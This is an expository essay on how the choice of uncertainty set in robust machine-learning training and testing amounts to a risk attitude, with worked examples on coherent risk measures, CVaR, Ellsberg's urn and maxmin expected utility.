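# How the choice of uncertainty set in robust training encodes a risk attitude

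## What it means to train or test against a set of possibilities

Robust training prepares a machine-learning system for the worst case among several possibilities, whereas ordinary training prepares it for the typical case. Worst-case testing applies the same idea to a finished system. The possibilities may be small changes to an image, shifts in the population that uses a product, or attackers with a given number of tries. The designer decides which possibilities to include, and together they form the uncertainty set. Including only mild departures from ordinary conditions produces a system tuned to those conditions, while including extreme ones makes the system more cautious but usually somewhat worse in everyday use. Choosing the set therefore means choosing how cautious to be, even when a paper presents it as one technical setting among many.

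### From the average to the worst case

Ordinary training starts from a loss, a number that measures how badly a model does on a single case. Write $\theta$ for the adjustable parameters of the model, $z$ for a case (say, an image together with its correct label) and $\ell(\theta; z)$ for the loss. Write $P$ for the nominal distribution, which is the distribution of cases the designer starts from, usually that of the training data. Training looks for the parameters with the lowest average loss:

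$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the expected value, an average in which each case counts in proportion to its probability under $P$.

But these proportions can be accidental. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) gives a medical example in which patients are grouped by the combination of tests their doctors ordered. The group shares in the data therefore reflect past ordering habits, which may change. Even if the shares hold steady, a low average loss can hide poor results in a small group.

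In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset by pasting photographs of birds onto backgrounds, so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds mostly over land. Of 4,795 training images, only 56 showed a waterbird on land. A standard image classifier had an average test accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% in its worst group. A model can rely on the background and lose little average accuracy, because the background indicates the right answer for most pictures.

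Worst-case training replaces the single distribution $P$ with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q}\left[\ell(\theta; z)\right]$$

The inner step finds the distribution in the set under which a model's expected loss is highest. That loss is the model's worst-case loss, and the outer step picks the parameters that minimize it. Testing needs only the inner step, since the model is already fixed.

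The general method is called distributionally robust optimisation. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Many distributions share the same mean and variance, and Scarf's vendor prepares for the worst of them.

### Nominal distribution, family and size

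Most uncertainty sets have a nominal distribution at the centre, a family and a size. The family is the kind of departure from the nominal distribution that the set allows, and the size, also called the radius or budget, is how far the departure may go.

Several families of uncertainty sets are common. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists sets based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence (how strongly one distribution reweights the cases of another), the Wasserstein distance (how much probability must move between cases, and how far, to turn one distribution into another), the worst tail of the losses, and groups the designer defines in advance.

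As the uncertainty set grows, the worst-case loss moves from the average loss toward the loss on the worst single case. At radius zero the set contains only the nominal distribution, so the worst-case loss equals the average loss. At the other extreme the set contains every distribution over the possible cases, and Kuhn and colleagues observe that the designer is then guarding against the worst single case. This is because an average can never exceed its largest term, and a distribution that puts all its probability on the worst case reaches that term. They also warn that a set this large can be too conservative for practical use, because it treats every case equally, however improbable.

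The set of possibilities takes different forms in different fields. In image recognition, an attacker may change each pixel value by up to a fixed amount. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) gives 8/255 of the full brightness range as the common limit for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. In work on population shifts, the set contains every possible mixture of the groups the designer lists. In security testing, an attacker gets a number of attempts, and the tester counts the system as broken if any of them succeeds.

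The pixel budget leads to a slightly different formula, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of their work:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} \ell(\theta; x + \delta, y)\right]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, and $S$ the set of permitted changes $\delta$. The maximum is now inside the average, so the attacker can alter each image separately but cannot choose which images appear. A model trained this way is protected against altered images but, by design, not against a change in what people photograph. The permitted changes are tiny, but they can greatly reduce accuracy. *VanillaBench* (2026) reports that robust CIFAR-10 models classify 82–94% of unaltered images correctly, but only 27–64% when an attacker can use the 8/255 budget.

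The arithmetic is simpler with a list of groups. The expected loss under a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture always consists entirely of the group with the highest loss. *RobustDebias* (2026) applies this version to language models, using groups of sentences that contain gendered language or religious terms, to reduce bias. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups prompts by difficulty so that frequent or easy problems do not dominate training.

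When a model is tested against attacks, the set of possibilities is a set of attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model to date on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. That ranking applies to the attackers in the benchmark and the number of tries they get, and it may not hold for a larger set that includes more persistent attackers.

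### Two models and ten kinds of request

To see the effect of the set's size, suppose an assistant receives ten types of request, all equally common in the training data. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine types and 11 on the tenth. Model B has a loss of 3 on all ten.

The mean loss of A is $(9 \times 1 + 11)/10 = 2$ and the mean loss of B is 3, so A is the better model on average. If the uncertainty set contains every possible mix of the ten types, the worst mix for A contains only the tenth type and gives a loss of 11. B's loss is 3 under any mix, so B is much better in the unrestricted worst case.

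Sets between these extremes allow the tenth type to become more common, but only up to a limit. If its share is $s$, A's expected loss is $1 + 10s$.

| Largest share the tenth type may take | Worst-case loss of A | Worst-case loss of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (nominal mix) | 2 | 3 | A |
| 15% | 2.5 | 3 | A |
| 20% | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 50% | 6 | 3 | B |
| 100% | 11 | 3 | B |

The ranking reverses at 20%. The models are the same in every row, and their losses are known exactly. Two engineers could agree on every measurement and still ship different models because one allows for the rare request's frequency to double and the other for a fivefold increase.

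The family of sets matters as well as the size. If a set lets the shares of the first nine types vary freely but fixes the tenth at one request in ten, A's loss is 2 under every mix in the set, and A wins however large the set is. Even a large set of this kind gives no protection against a rise in the tenth type's share.

Such reversals occur in real systems. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) plots the accuracy of defended image classifiers against the size of the perturbation budget and finds pairs whose curves cross. One defence is more accurate at the reference budget of AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks, and the other is more accurate at a larger budget. The scores at the reference budget alone do not show that the order reverses.

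The example assumes a real trade-off between average and worst-case performance, but large neural networks can blur it. A network that fits its training data perfectly has almost no loss on any training group, so it is close to optimal by both measures. Sagawa and colleagues found this on a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the task was to recognise hair colour. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on new images was 41.1% whether they trained on average loss or worst-group loss. They then added a strong penalty that kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Average-loss training now gave 95.8% accuracy overall and 37.8% in the worst group, while worst-group training gave 93.5% and 86.7%. These two networks differ much as A and B do, though protecting the worst group required a far smaller sacrifice in average performance than in the invented example.

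### Known odds, unknown odds and Ellsberg's urn

The choice between A and B depends on which mixes the designer thinks possible, and also on the designer's attitude to risk. Decision theorists studied such attitudes long before anyone trained a neural network.

Suppose a company knows that the ten types of request will keep arriving equally often. It still cannot tell which request comes next, and with model A it faces a one-in-ten chance of a loss of 11. Uncertainty of this sort, about outcomes whose probabilities are known, is risk. If the company does not know the future mix, it is uncertain about the probabilities themselves, and that is ambiguity. A person may dislike either one. (The mathematics of the two turns out to be close: Kuhn and colleagues point to a direct link between worst-case expectations and coherent risk measures, a class of rules for scoring uncertain losses.)

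The distinction goes back at least to 1921, when the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes each published a book on it. *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm* (Gilboa and Marinacci, 2011) quotes a later passage in which Keynes contrasts roulette with the prospect of a European war or the price of copper twenty years ahead, where he saw no scientific basis for calculating a probability. Knight's position was less radical than his reputation suggests. *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion* (Machina and Siniscalchi, 2013) notes that he thought people without objective odds would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

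Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 article gave a reason to doubt that. *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) presents the thought experiment with an urn of 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball, and a person can choose among four bets on its colour, each paying 10 or nothing.

| Bet | Pays 10 if the ball is | Chance of winning | Lowest expected payoff |
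|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | black | 1/3 | 3.33 |
| 2 | red | between 0 and 2/3 | 0 |
| 3 | black or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 | 3.33 |
| 4 | red or yellow | 2/3 | 6.67 |

People typically choose bet 1 over bet 2 and bet 4 over bet 3. Ellsberg expected these choices, and Machina and Siniscalchi report that experiments have confirmed them. In both cases people pick the bet with known odds, a preference theorists call ambiguity aversion.

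No single probability distribution fits both choices. Suppose a person did have one in mind. Preferring bet 1 to bet 2 would mean

$$P(\text{black}) > P(\text{red}).$$

Preferring bet 4 to bet 3 would mean

$$P(\text{red}) + P(\text{yellow}) > P(\text{black}) + P(\text{yellow}).$$

Subtracting $P(\text{yellow})$ from both sides leaves red more probable than black, which contradicts the first choice. Ordinary risk aversion does not explain these choices either. All four bets have the same two payoffs, so only the chance of winning can matter to someone who assigns definite probabilities.

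A set of distributions does fit. The rule of maxmin expected utility values an option $f$ by its lowest expected utility over a set $C$ of probability distributions:

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C}\; \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[u(f)\right]$$

Here $u$ measures how much the person values each outcome. For the urn, let $C$ contain every distribution that gives black a probability of 1/3 and splits the remaining 2/3 between red and yellow, and let utility equal the payoff. Bet 1 is worth 10/3 and bet 4 is worth 20/3 whatever the split. Bet 2 is worth nothing in its worst case, when the urn holds no red balls, and bet 3 is worth 10/3 in its worst case, when the urn holds no yellow balls. Comparing worst cases therefore ranks bet 1 above bet 2 and bet 4 above bet 3 without contradiction.

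Before this formula, the statistician Abraham Wald set out the minimax rule (choose the option whose largest loss is smallest). Gilboa and Marinacci connect maxmin expected utility to the version Wald published in 1950, and Mądry and colleagues also credit him for the form of their training problem. In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person's preferences satisfy a short list of axioms if and only if the person ranks options as if by the maxmin formula, with some utility function and some set $C$.

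Two of those axioms matter most. Standard theory holds that if a person prefers $f$ to $g$, mixing both with the same third option never changes the preference. Gilboa and Schmeidler keep this requirement only for third options that give the same prospect in every state of the world. They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which a mixture of two equally good options is at least as good as either one. The urn shows why somebody might accept this axiom. A bet on red may have no chance of winning, and so may a bet on yellow. But if a fair coin decides between the two bets, the chance of winning is known to be exactly 1/3, whatever the urn contains.

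Whether a rational person should care about that difference is disputed, and Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard the usual choices as a mistake. The formal match with robust training holds either way. Let utility be the negative of the loss, and let $C$ be the uncertainty set $\mathcal{Q}$. Choosing the model with the highest $V$ is then the same as choosing the one with the lowest worst-case loss. Model B, whose expected loss is 3 under any mix of requests, corresponds to the bet on black. Model A corresponds to the bet on red, with an expected loss anywhere from 1 to 11 depending on a mix the designer doesn't know.

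## How a worst-case set and an attitude to risk turn into each other

A designer may choose model B because the tenth type of request could become more common. Another designer may be certain that the mix will never change and still choose B, because a loss of 11 seems bad enough to deserve more weight than its frequency. A theorem from mathematical finance explains why doubt about the odds and dislike of large losses can lead to the same choice. For a broad class of attitudes to risk, each attitude ranks options exactly as the worst case over some uncertainty set would, and the ranking from any uncertainty set matches that of some attitude in the class.

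### Four axioms for scoring a loss

The class comes from finance. In *Coherent Measures of Risk*, Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) examined rules that exchanges and regulators used to judge how risky a trader's holdings were. They proposed four properties that a good rule should have and called any rule with all four coherent.

A risk measure $\rho$ takes an uncertain loss $X$, a list of losses with one entry per case, and returns a single score, where lower is better. Model A has a loss of 1 on nine cases and 11 on the tenth, and model B has a loss of 3 on all ten.

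| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If $X \le Y$ in every case, then $\rho(X) \le \rho(Y)$ |
| Translation invariance | $\rho(X + c) = \rho(X) + c$ for any constant $c$ |
| Convexity | $\rho(\lambda X + (1-\lambda) Y) \le \lambda \rho(X) + (1-\lambda)\rho(Y)$ for $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 |
| Positive homogeneity | $\rho(\lambda X) = \lambda \rho(X)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$ |

Monotonicity means that a model that never does worse than another cannot get a worse score. A popular kind of rule violates this. Suppose an engineer scores each model by its mean loss plus one standard deviation, so that B gets 3. If B is improved so that it loses nothing on the tenth type, its mean falls to 2.7 but its standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.9. Its score becomes 3.6, so the engineer would reject the new version even though it does better on one type and no worse on the others. Ang, Sun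 and Yao, in *On the Dual Representation of Coherent Risk Measures*, analyse a repaired rule that counts only deviations above the mean. This rule is coherent as long as the weight on those deviations is at most 1.

Translation invariance means that adding 0.5 to the loss on every request raises the score by 0.5. Together with positive homogeneity, it implies that a certain loss of 3 has a score of 3. So $\rho(X)$ is the certain loss that the decision-maker finds as bad as $X$.

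Convexity means that spreading a risk never makes it worse. Let A′ be a copy of A whose weak spot is the ninth type of request instead of the tenth. A company that tosses a coin to send each request to A or A′ has an expected loss of 6 on two types and 1 on the other eight. In the unrestricted worst case, A and A′ each score 11 and the coin toss scores 6. A convex measure need not reward the split this generously, but it can't score the split above the average of the two models' scores. (Many texts list subadditivity, $\rho(X+Y) \le \rho(X) + \rho(Y)$, in place of convexity. Given positive homogeneity, the two are equivalent.)

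Positive homogeneity ensures that switching from dollars to cents leaves every ranking unchanged. But it also means that someone who prefers A to B must still prefer A when every loss is a thousand times larger. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, consider this questionable in finance, because any position acceptable at a small scale must then be acceptable at every scale.

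### Every coherent measure is a worst case

The representation theorem states that a risk measure is coherent exactly when some set $\mathcal{Q}$ of probability distributions satisfies

$$\rho(X) = \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \mathbb{E}_Q[X]$$

for every loss $X$. The symbol $\sup$ stands for the maximum, or for the limiting value if no single distribution attains it. The right-hand side is the worst-case loss over an uncertainty set. (With infinitely many cases the theorem also needs a continuity condition, which Ang and colleagues include among their axioms.)

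Getting from a set to a coherent measure is easy. Every expected value satisfies all four axioms, and taking the largest of several expected values preserves them. *Conformal-DRO* (2026), a method that calibrates uncertainty sets on data, uses this argument to prove in one sentence that its risk score is coherent. The argument requires the set to stay fixed while the losses vary. If testers search harder for failures in some models than in others, the models' worst-case scores come from different sets, and the axioms may fail.

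Deriving a set from a coherent measure takes more steps. Suppose there are $n$ cases, so that a loss is a point in $n$-dimensional space. Let $\mathcal{A}$ contain every loss with a score of zero or less. Convexity and positive homogeneity make $\mathcal{A}$ a convex cone, so it contains all weighted averages and positive multiples of its members. By monotonicity, it also contains every loss with no positive entries.

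Now take any loss $X$ and a number $m$ slightly below $\rho(X)$. By translation invariance, $X - m$ has the score $\rho(X) - m$. This is positive, so $X - m$ lies outside the cone. A standard result of geometry is that a flat surface always fits between a closed convex set and a point outside it. Here the surface corresponds to a list of weights $q_1, \dots, q_n$ with

$$\sum_i q_i Y_i \le 0 \;\text{ for every } Y \in \mathcal{A}, \qquad \sum_i q_i (X_i - m) > 0.$$

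None of the weights can be negative. If $q_i$ were negative, a loss of $-1$ in case $i$ and $0$ elsewhere would belong to $\mathcal{A}$ but have a positive weighted sum. Dividing the weights by their total therefore gives a probability distribution.

For any loss $Y$, the shifted loss $Y - \rho(Y)$ has score zero and belongs to $\mathcal{A}$, so the expected value of $Y$ under these weights is at most $\rho(Y)$. The expected value of $X$ under the same weights exceeds $m$. Since $m$ can be arbitrarily close to $\rho(X)$, the worst expected loss over all the distributions obtained this way equals $\rho(X)$.

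The proof also shows how to recover the set from the scores. The set contains exactly the distributions under which no loss has an expected value above its score, and Ang and colleagues note that no other closed convex set represents the same risk measure. The largest share the set allows for the tenth type is the score of a loss that is 1 on that type and 0 on the rest. An engineer who finds this loss as bad as a loss of 0.2 on every request behaves as if the tenth type's share could reach 20%, even if they know it is 10%.

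Statisticians had a version of the theorem for finitely many cases before anyone used the term "coherent measure"; Ang and colleagues point to a 1981 book by Peter Huber. Decision theorists derived the same formula from axioms about preferences and called it maxmin expected utility. Föllmer and Weber explain that the convexity of $\rho$ expresses the uncertainty aversion in Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms.

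### From data to an uncertainty set and back

In engineering and logistics, uncertainty sets often contain numbers instead of probability distributions. A planner might allow steel and fuel prices to take any values in some region. *Constructing uncertainty sets for robust linear optimization* (Bertsimas and Brown, 2009) shows how to derive such a region from data and a risk measure.

Suppose a decision $x$ lists the quantities to buy, $u$ lists the uncertain prices, and $x^\top u$ is the total cost. The planner has $N$ past price lists $u^1, \dots, u^N$. Bertsimas and Brown start from a coherent risk measure, which comes with a set $\mathcal{Q}$ of distributions over the $N$ observations. Because the cost is linear, the expected cost under weights $q$ is the same as the cost at the weighted average of the price lists. Hence

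$$\rho(x^\top u) = \max_{q \in \mathcal{Q}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\, x^\top u^i = \max_{v \in \mathcal{U}} x^\top v, \qquad \mathcal{U} = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i u^i : q \in \mathcal{Q} \Big\}.$$

The region $\mathcal{U}$ is convex and lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex region that contains every observation. The risk score is then below a budget exactly when the cost is below that budget for every price list in $\mathcal{U}$.

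*Constructing Risk Measures from Uncertainty Sets* (Natarajan, Pachamanova and Sim, 2009) goes in the reverse direction, from set to risk measure. It starts with a closed convex region inside the hull and scores each decision by its highest cost there. Every point of the region is a weighted average of observations, so the region corresponds to a set of distributions, and the score is coherent. *Restricted Risk Measures and Robust Optimization* (Lagos, Espinoza and colleagues) gives a proof that treats the axioms separately and shows that the region can extend outside the hull unless monotonicity holds.

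For the two models, each observation is the pair of losses of A and B on one type of request. Nine observations are $(1, 3)$ and the tenth is $(11, 3)$, so the hull is the line segment between these two points. A decision is the share of traffic that each model gets. An engineer who thinks A's average loss could be anywhere from 1.5 to 4 has chosen a shorter segment inside the hull, where the tenth type makes up 5% to 30% of requests.

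Suppose the engineer stretches the range to 12 for extra safety. No mix of the ten types gives A an average loss of 12, because that would take a weight of 1.1 on the tenth type and a total of $-0.1$ on the others. With this range, A would score worse than a model that always loses 11, although A never loses more than 11.

A more cautious risk measure enlarges the region, but only up to the edge of the hull. If an unrecorded type of request would cause a loss of 20, no coherent risk measure over the ten recorded types includes that loss.

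### Conditional value-at-risk, worked in full

Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases. Some authors, including Ang and colleagues, write $1 - \alpha$ for this fraction, so their 95% CVaR is the average over the worst 5%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) calls CVaR a common metric in risk-averse machine learning. With $N$ training examples, the estimate is the average of the largest $\alpha N$ losses, with $\alpha N$ rounded up if necessary.

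Its uncertainty set is

$$\mathcal{Q}_\alpha = \left\{ Q : Q(z) \le \frac{P(z)}{\alpha} \text{ for every case } z \right\},$$

which contains every distribution that makes no case more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable as it is under the nominal distribution $P$. At $\alpha = 0.25$, for example, no case can become more than four times as common.

The worst distribution in this set gives cases their maximum probability in order of loss, starting with the highest, until the probabilities add up to 1. Each of these cases has $1/\alpha$ times its nominal probability, so their nominal probabilities add up to $\alpha$. They are the worst fraction $\alpha$ of cases, in their original proportions, and the expected loss is their average loss.

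Ang and colleagues prove the same result with a threshold $\beta$. For any $Q$ in the set and any $\beta$,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[X] \;\le\; \beta + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[(X - \beta)_+\big] \;\le\; \beta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}_P\big[(X - \beta)_+\big],$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ replaces negative values by zero. The first inequality ignores any savings below the threshold, and the second uses the cap. The right-hand side is lowest when $\beta$ is the loss at which the worst fraction begins, and there it equals the CVaR. This form is also convenient for training. An engineer can minimize over the model's parameters and $\beta$ together, using averages under $P$ alone, and never has to search for the worst distribution.

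For model A and any $\alpha$ of at least 0.1, the worst fraction contains all requests of the tenth type, which have probability 0.1, and ordinary requests with a total probability of $\alpha - 0.1$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(A) = \frac{0.1 \times 11 + (\alpha - 0.1) \times 1}{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

Model B scores 3 at every $\alpha$, so the preference switches at $\alpha = 0.5$.

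| $\alpha$ | Cap on any case, as a multiple of its nominal probability | Largest share of the tenth type | Score of A | Score of B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 2 | 3 | A |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 12.5% | 2.25 | 3 | A |
| 0.5 | 2 | 20% | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 0.2 | 5 | 50% | 6 | 3 | B |
| 0.1 | 10 | 100% | 11 | 3 | B |

If one engineer allows for any type of request becoming up to five times as common, and another knows the frequencies but scores each model only on the fifth of requests it handles worst, they will give every model the same score.

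At $\alpha = 1$ no case may exceed its nominal probability. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, none can fall below it either, so the set contains only $P$. The decision-maker then cares only about the mean and is risk-neutral. As $\alpha$ shrinks, the score approaches the loss on the worst single case. A's score reaches that limit at $\alpha = 0.1$, because the tenth type alone makes up the worst tenth of requests.

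The choice of $\alpha$ can also affect the probabilities a model reports. Löhr and colleagues consider a classifier that must state probabilities for two classes whose true probabilities are 80% and 20%. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the class that occurs. The average loss is lowest when the classifier reports 80% and 20%. But if only the part of the loss above 0.5 counts, as in the CVaR formula, the best report is about 61% and 39%. A doctor who read the 39% as a frequency would think the unlikely class almost twice as common as it is.

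Löhr and colleagues also warn that the CVaR set surrounds an estimated distribution. If the estimate is poor, the true distribution may lie outside the set. Suppose the data put the tenth type at 10% but users send it 35% of the time. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the set allows that type at most 20%, so A's real average loss of 4.5 exceeds its supposed worst case of 3. A type with a nominal probability of zero stays at zero for every $\alpha$, because the set caps each type's probability at a multiple of its nominal value.

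### When it matters which case goes wrong

CVaR depends only on how often each size of loss occurs under $P$, so models A and A′ have the same CVaR at every $\alpha$, although they fail on different requests. Föllmer and Weber call such measures distribution-based. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent distribution-based measure is the largest of some collection of weighted averages of CVaRs. For instance, a manager who puts equal weight on the mean loss and the average loss in the worst tenth of cases gives A a score of $0.5 \times 2 + 0.5 \times 11 = 6.5$.

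Other uncertainty sets distinguish between A and A′. One is the earlier set that fixes only the tenth type's share, at one request in ten. A always scores 2 in that set, but the ninth type's share can rise to 90%, which gives A′ a worst-case score of $0.9 \times 11 + 0.1 \times 1 = 10$. An attitude toward known risks can't explain this gap by itself, because the two models have identical odds under the nominal mix. The set also reflects an assumption about which requests might become more common.

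Perturbation budgets in image recognition are similar, since an attacker can replace a photograph only with one that looks almost the same. Ang and colleagues discuss a closely related measure, which divides the cases into blocks with fixed probabilities and averages the worst loss from each block. If types one to five form one block and types six to ten another, A scores $(1 + 11)/2 = 6$. The training problem of Mądry and colleagues has this structure, with a block for each photograph and its permitted alterations. The measure is coherent, so the theorem applies. But it takes the worst case only within each block, so describing it as a general dislike of large losses would be misleading.

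### Translating a radius into a preference

The radius of many uncertainty sets is harder to interpret than the cap of a CVaR set. Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, point out that a business manager can hardly relate a Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.01 to sales or returns. They propose translating the radius into the probability of a stated loss. In their illustration, a radius of 0.01 has the same effect on a portfolio as limiting the chance of a return below −13% to 2%.

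They also derive an approximation for small radii. Restated for losses, with a Kullback–Leibler radius $r$, it is

$$\max_{Q} \mathbb{E}_Q[X] \approx \mathbb{E}_P[X] + \sqrt{2r\,\mathrm{Var}_P(X)}.$$

A's losses have a mean of 2 and a variance of 9, so its worst-case loss is roughly $2 + 3\sqrt{2r}$. This reaches B's score of 3 at a radius of about 0.056. The exact switch occurs when the tenth type's share reaches 20%, at a radius of

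$$0.2 \ln \frac{0.2}{0.1} + 0.8 \ln \frac{0.8}{0.9} \approx 0.044.$$

A Kullback–Leibler radius of 0.044 and a CVaR with $\alpha = 0.5$ therefore both produce a tie between A and B, but they express different attitudes to risk. Suppose a model C loses 1 on five types and 4 on the other five. Its average loss over the worst half is 4, so CVaR ranks it below B. Within the Kullback–Leibler set, the five costly types can rise only from 50% to about 65% of requests, so C scores about 2.94 and ranks above B. A single observed choice is thus compatible with many closed convex sets, although a full ranking of all possible losses would identify one.

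Ma and colleagues' translation has a similar limit. They match a radius to a loss probability when the two portfolio problems have the same optimal value, but the two criteria may still rank other portfolios differently.

### Attitudes without an uncertainty set

The theorem does not cover some familiar risk measures. *A Composite Bayesian Risk–Distributionally Robust Optimization Model for Stochastic Programming* (2026) lists the mean, the worst case and CVaR as coherent, the entropic risk measure as convex but not coherent, and value-at-risk as neither.

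The entropic measure, $\frac{1}{\gamma} \ln \mathbb{E}_P[e^{\gamma X}]$, gives extra weight to large losses and lacks only positive homogeneity. With $\gamma = 0.1$, A scores about 2.59 and B scores 3, so A is preferred. If every loss doubles, A scores about 6.94 and B scores 6, so B is preferred. Many people would find this reasonable, as they accept a gamble for small stakes and refuse it for large ones. No uncertainty set can reproduce the reversal, because doubling all losses doubles every worst case. Measures of this kind can still be written as a worst case over distributions, but each distribution carries a penalty that makes implausible ones count for less, instead of being simply inside or outside a set.

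Value-at-risk differs more deeply because it violates convexity, so spreading risk can make the score worse. At level $\alpha$ it is the smallest number that the loss exceeds with a probability of at most $\alpha$. In 2015 Föllmer and Weber called it the industry standard in finance. At $\alpha = 0.1$ model A scores 1, because only one request in ten has a higher loss. The score would still be 1 if the loss on the tenth type were 11,000. A′ also scores 1. But the coin toss between A and A′ has an expected loss of 6 on a fifth of requests, so its value-at-risk is 6.

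A release test has the same flaw if it requires that no more than 10% of requests cause a loss above 2. No uncertainty set corresponds to such a test. A passes it and B fails, however large A's loss is on the tenth type.

A few extreme records can hardly change value-at-risk, a statistical advantage that Föllmer and Weber weigh against its defects. If a faulty record raised the measured loss on the tenth type from 11 to 20, the CVaR at $\alpha = 0.1$ would also rise to 20, while value-at-risk would stay at 1. CVaR is meant to be sensitive to rare, large losses, which also makes it sensitive to errors in measuring them.

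### The same ranking for different reasons

Even for a coherent measure, the set alone doesn't determine the whole attitude to risk, because the loss function may already include some caution. Suppose an engineer squares the losses before averaging them. A's mean becomes $(9 \times 1 + 121)/10 = 13$ and B's becomes 9. The engineer now prefers B, even though the uncertainty set contains only the nominal distribution. A colleague who saw only that the radius was zero would wrongly conclude that the engineer was indifferent to risk.

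The theorem also doesn't show why someone chose a particular risk measure or uncertainty set. The axioms don't include a set of distributions, which appears only when a mathematician rewrites the score. An engineer can choose $\alpha = 0.2$ because they dislike bad outcomes, without believing that any request will become five times as common. Another can choose the equivalent fivefold cap after studying past shifts in demand, without any particular feeling about large losses.

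The two engineers' scores agree on every model, but new information about demand can lead them to different choices. Suppose a contract now guarantees that each of the ten types will always make up exactly a tenth of requests. The engineer who chose B for fear of a shift in demand should switch to A, which has the lower average loss. The engineer who chose B out of dislike for large losses should keep it, having learned nothing new from the contract.

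## Telling evidence apart from caution when writing the set down

Suppose an engineer prepares for every mix in which the tenth type of request makes up 7% to 23% of traffic. Model A then has a worst-case loss of 3.3, so the engineer ships model B. The training code is the same whether the logs support exactly that range and the engineer is guarding against everything the evidence allows, or the logs support 5% to 25% and the engineer has decided that the middle four-fifths is enough.

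The difference appears when better logs narrow the range to between 9% and 21%. An engineer who guards against the whole range now allows a share of 21%, gives A a score of 3.1 and keeps B. An engineer who guards against the middle four-fifths allows 19.8%, gives A a score of 2.98 and switches to A. If the company wrote down only "7% to 23%", nobody can work out which model it should now ship.

A wide uncertainty set may come from thin evidence, great caution or some of each. Economists call this an identification problem because the same observations fit several combinations of causes. Giraud and Tallon (2009), in *Are Beliefs a Matter of Taste?*, explain that maxmin expected utility cannot separate evidence from caution because its axioms concern only choices, not the information behind them. Judging each option by its worst case is extremely pessimistic if the set contains every distribution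 the information allows, but it may be fairly moderate if the set is much smaller.

Applied work often treats the size of an uncertainty set as a measure of both how little is known and how cautious someone is. In *Modeling Uncertainty as Ambiguity*, a review of ambiguity in macroeconomics and finance, Ilut and Schneider (2022) treat a larger set as a sign of more ambiguity. They also advise that it often makes sense to keep the set small, to match what people will pay for insurance against ambiguity, but that amount depends on people's attitudes as well as their information. In *Distributionally Robust Rational Inattention*, Melo (2026) calls the radius of a set the degree of robustness, which sounds like something a designer chooses, but describes an unlimited radius as maximal ambiguity, which sounds like a gap in what the designer knows.

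### One price, three explanations

Ellsberg's urn shows how hard it is to tell evidence apart from caution. A third of its balls are black and the rest are red or yellow in unknown proportion, so the evidence puts the chance of drawing red between 0 and 2/3, with a midpoint of 1/3. Suppose a gambler who values money in proportion to its amount will pay at most 1/4 for a bet that returns 1 if the ball is red. At least three explanations fit this price.

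| Range the gambler considers possible for red | How the gambler uses the range | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2/3 | Shrinks it to a quarter of its width, then takes the worst case | 1/4 |
| 1/4 to 5/12 | Takes the worst case | 1/4 |
| 0 to 2/3 | Averages the worst case (weight 5/8) and the best case (weight 3/8) | 1/4 |

In the first row, shrinking the range to a fraction $\lambda$ of its width leaves red between $(1-\lambda)/3$ and $(1+\lambda)/3$. The bet is then worth $(1-\lambda)/3$, which equals 1/4 when $\lambda = 1/4$. The second gambler is a total pessimist with a narrow range of beliefs.

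Offering more bets on the same draw does not help tell the three accounts apart, because the three gamblers agree on every such bet. The expected payoff of each bet changes linearly with the chance of red. In all three accounts, the gambler values a bet that gains from red as if red's chance were 1/4, and a bet that gains from yellow as if red's chance were 5/12.

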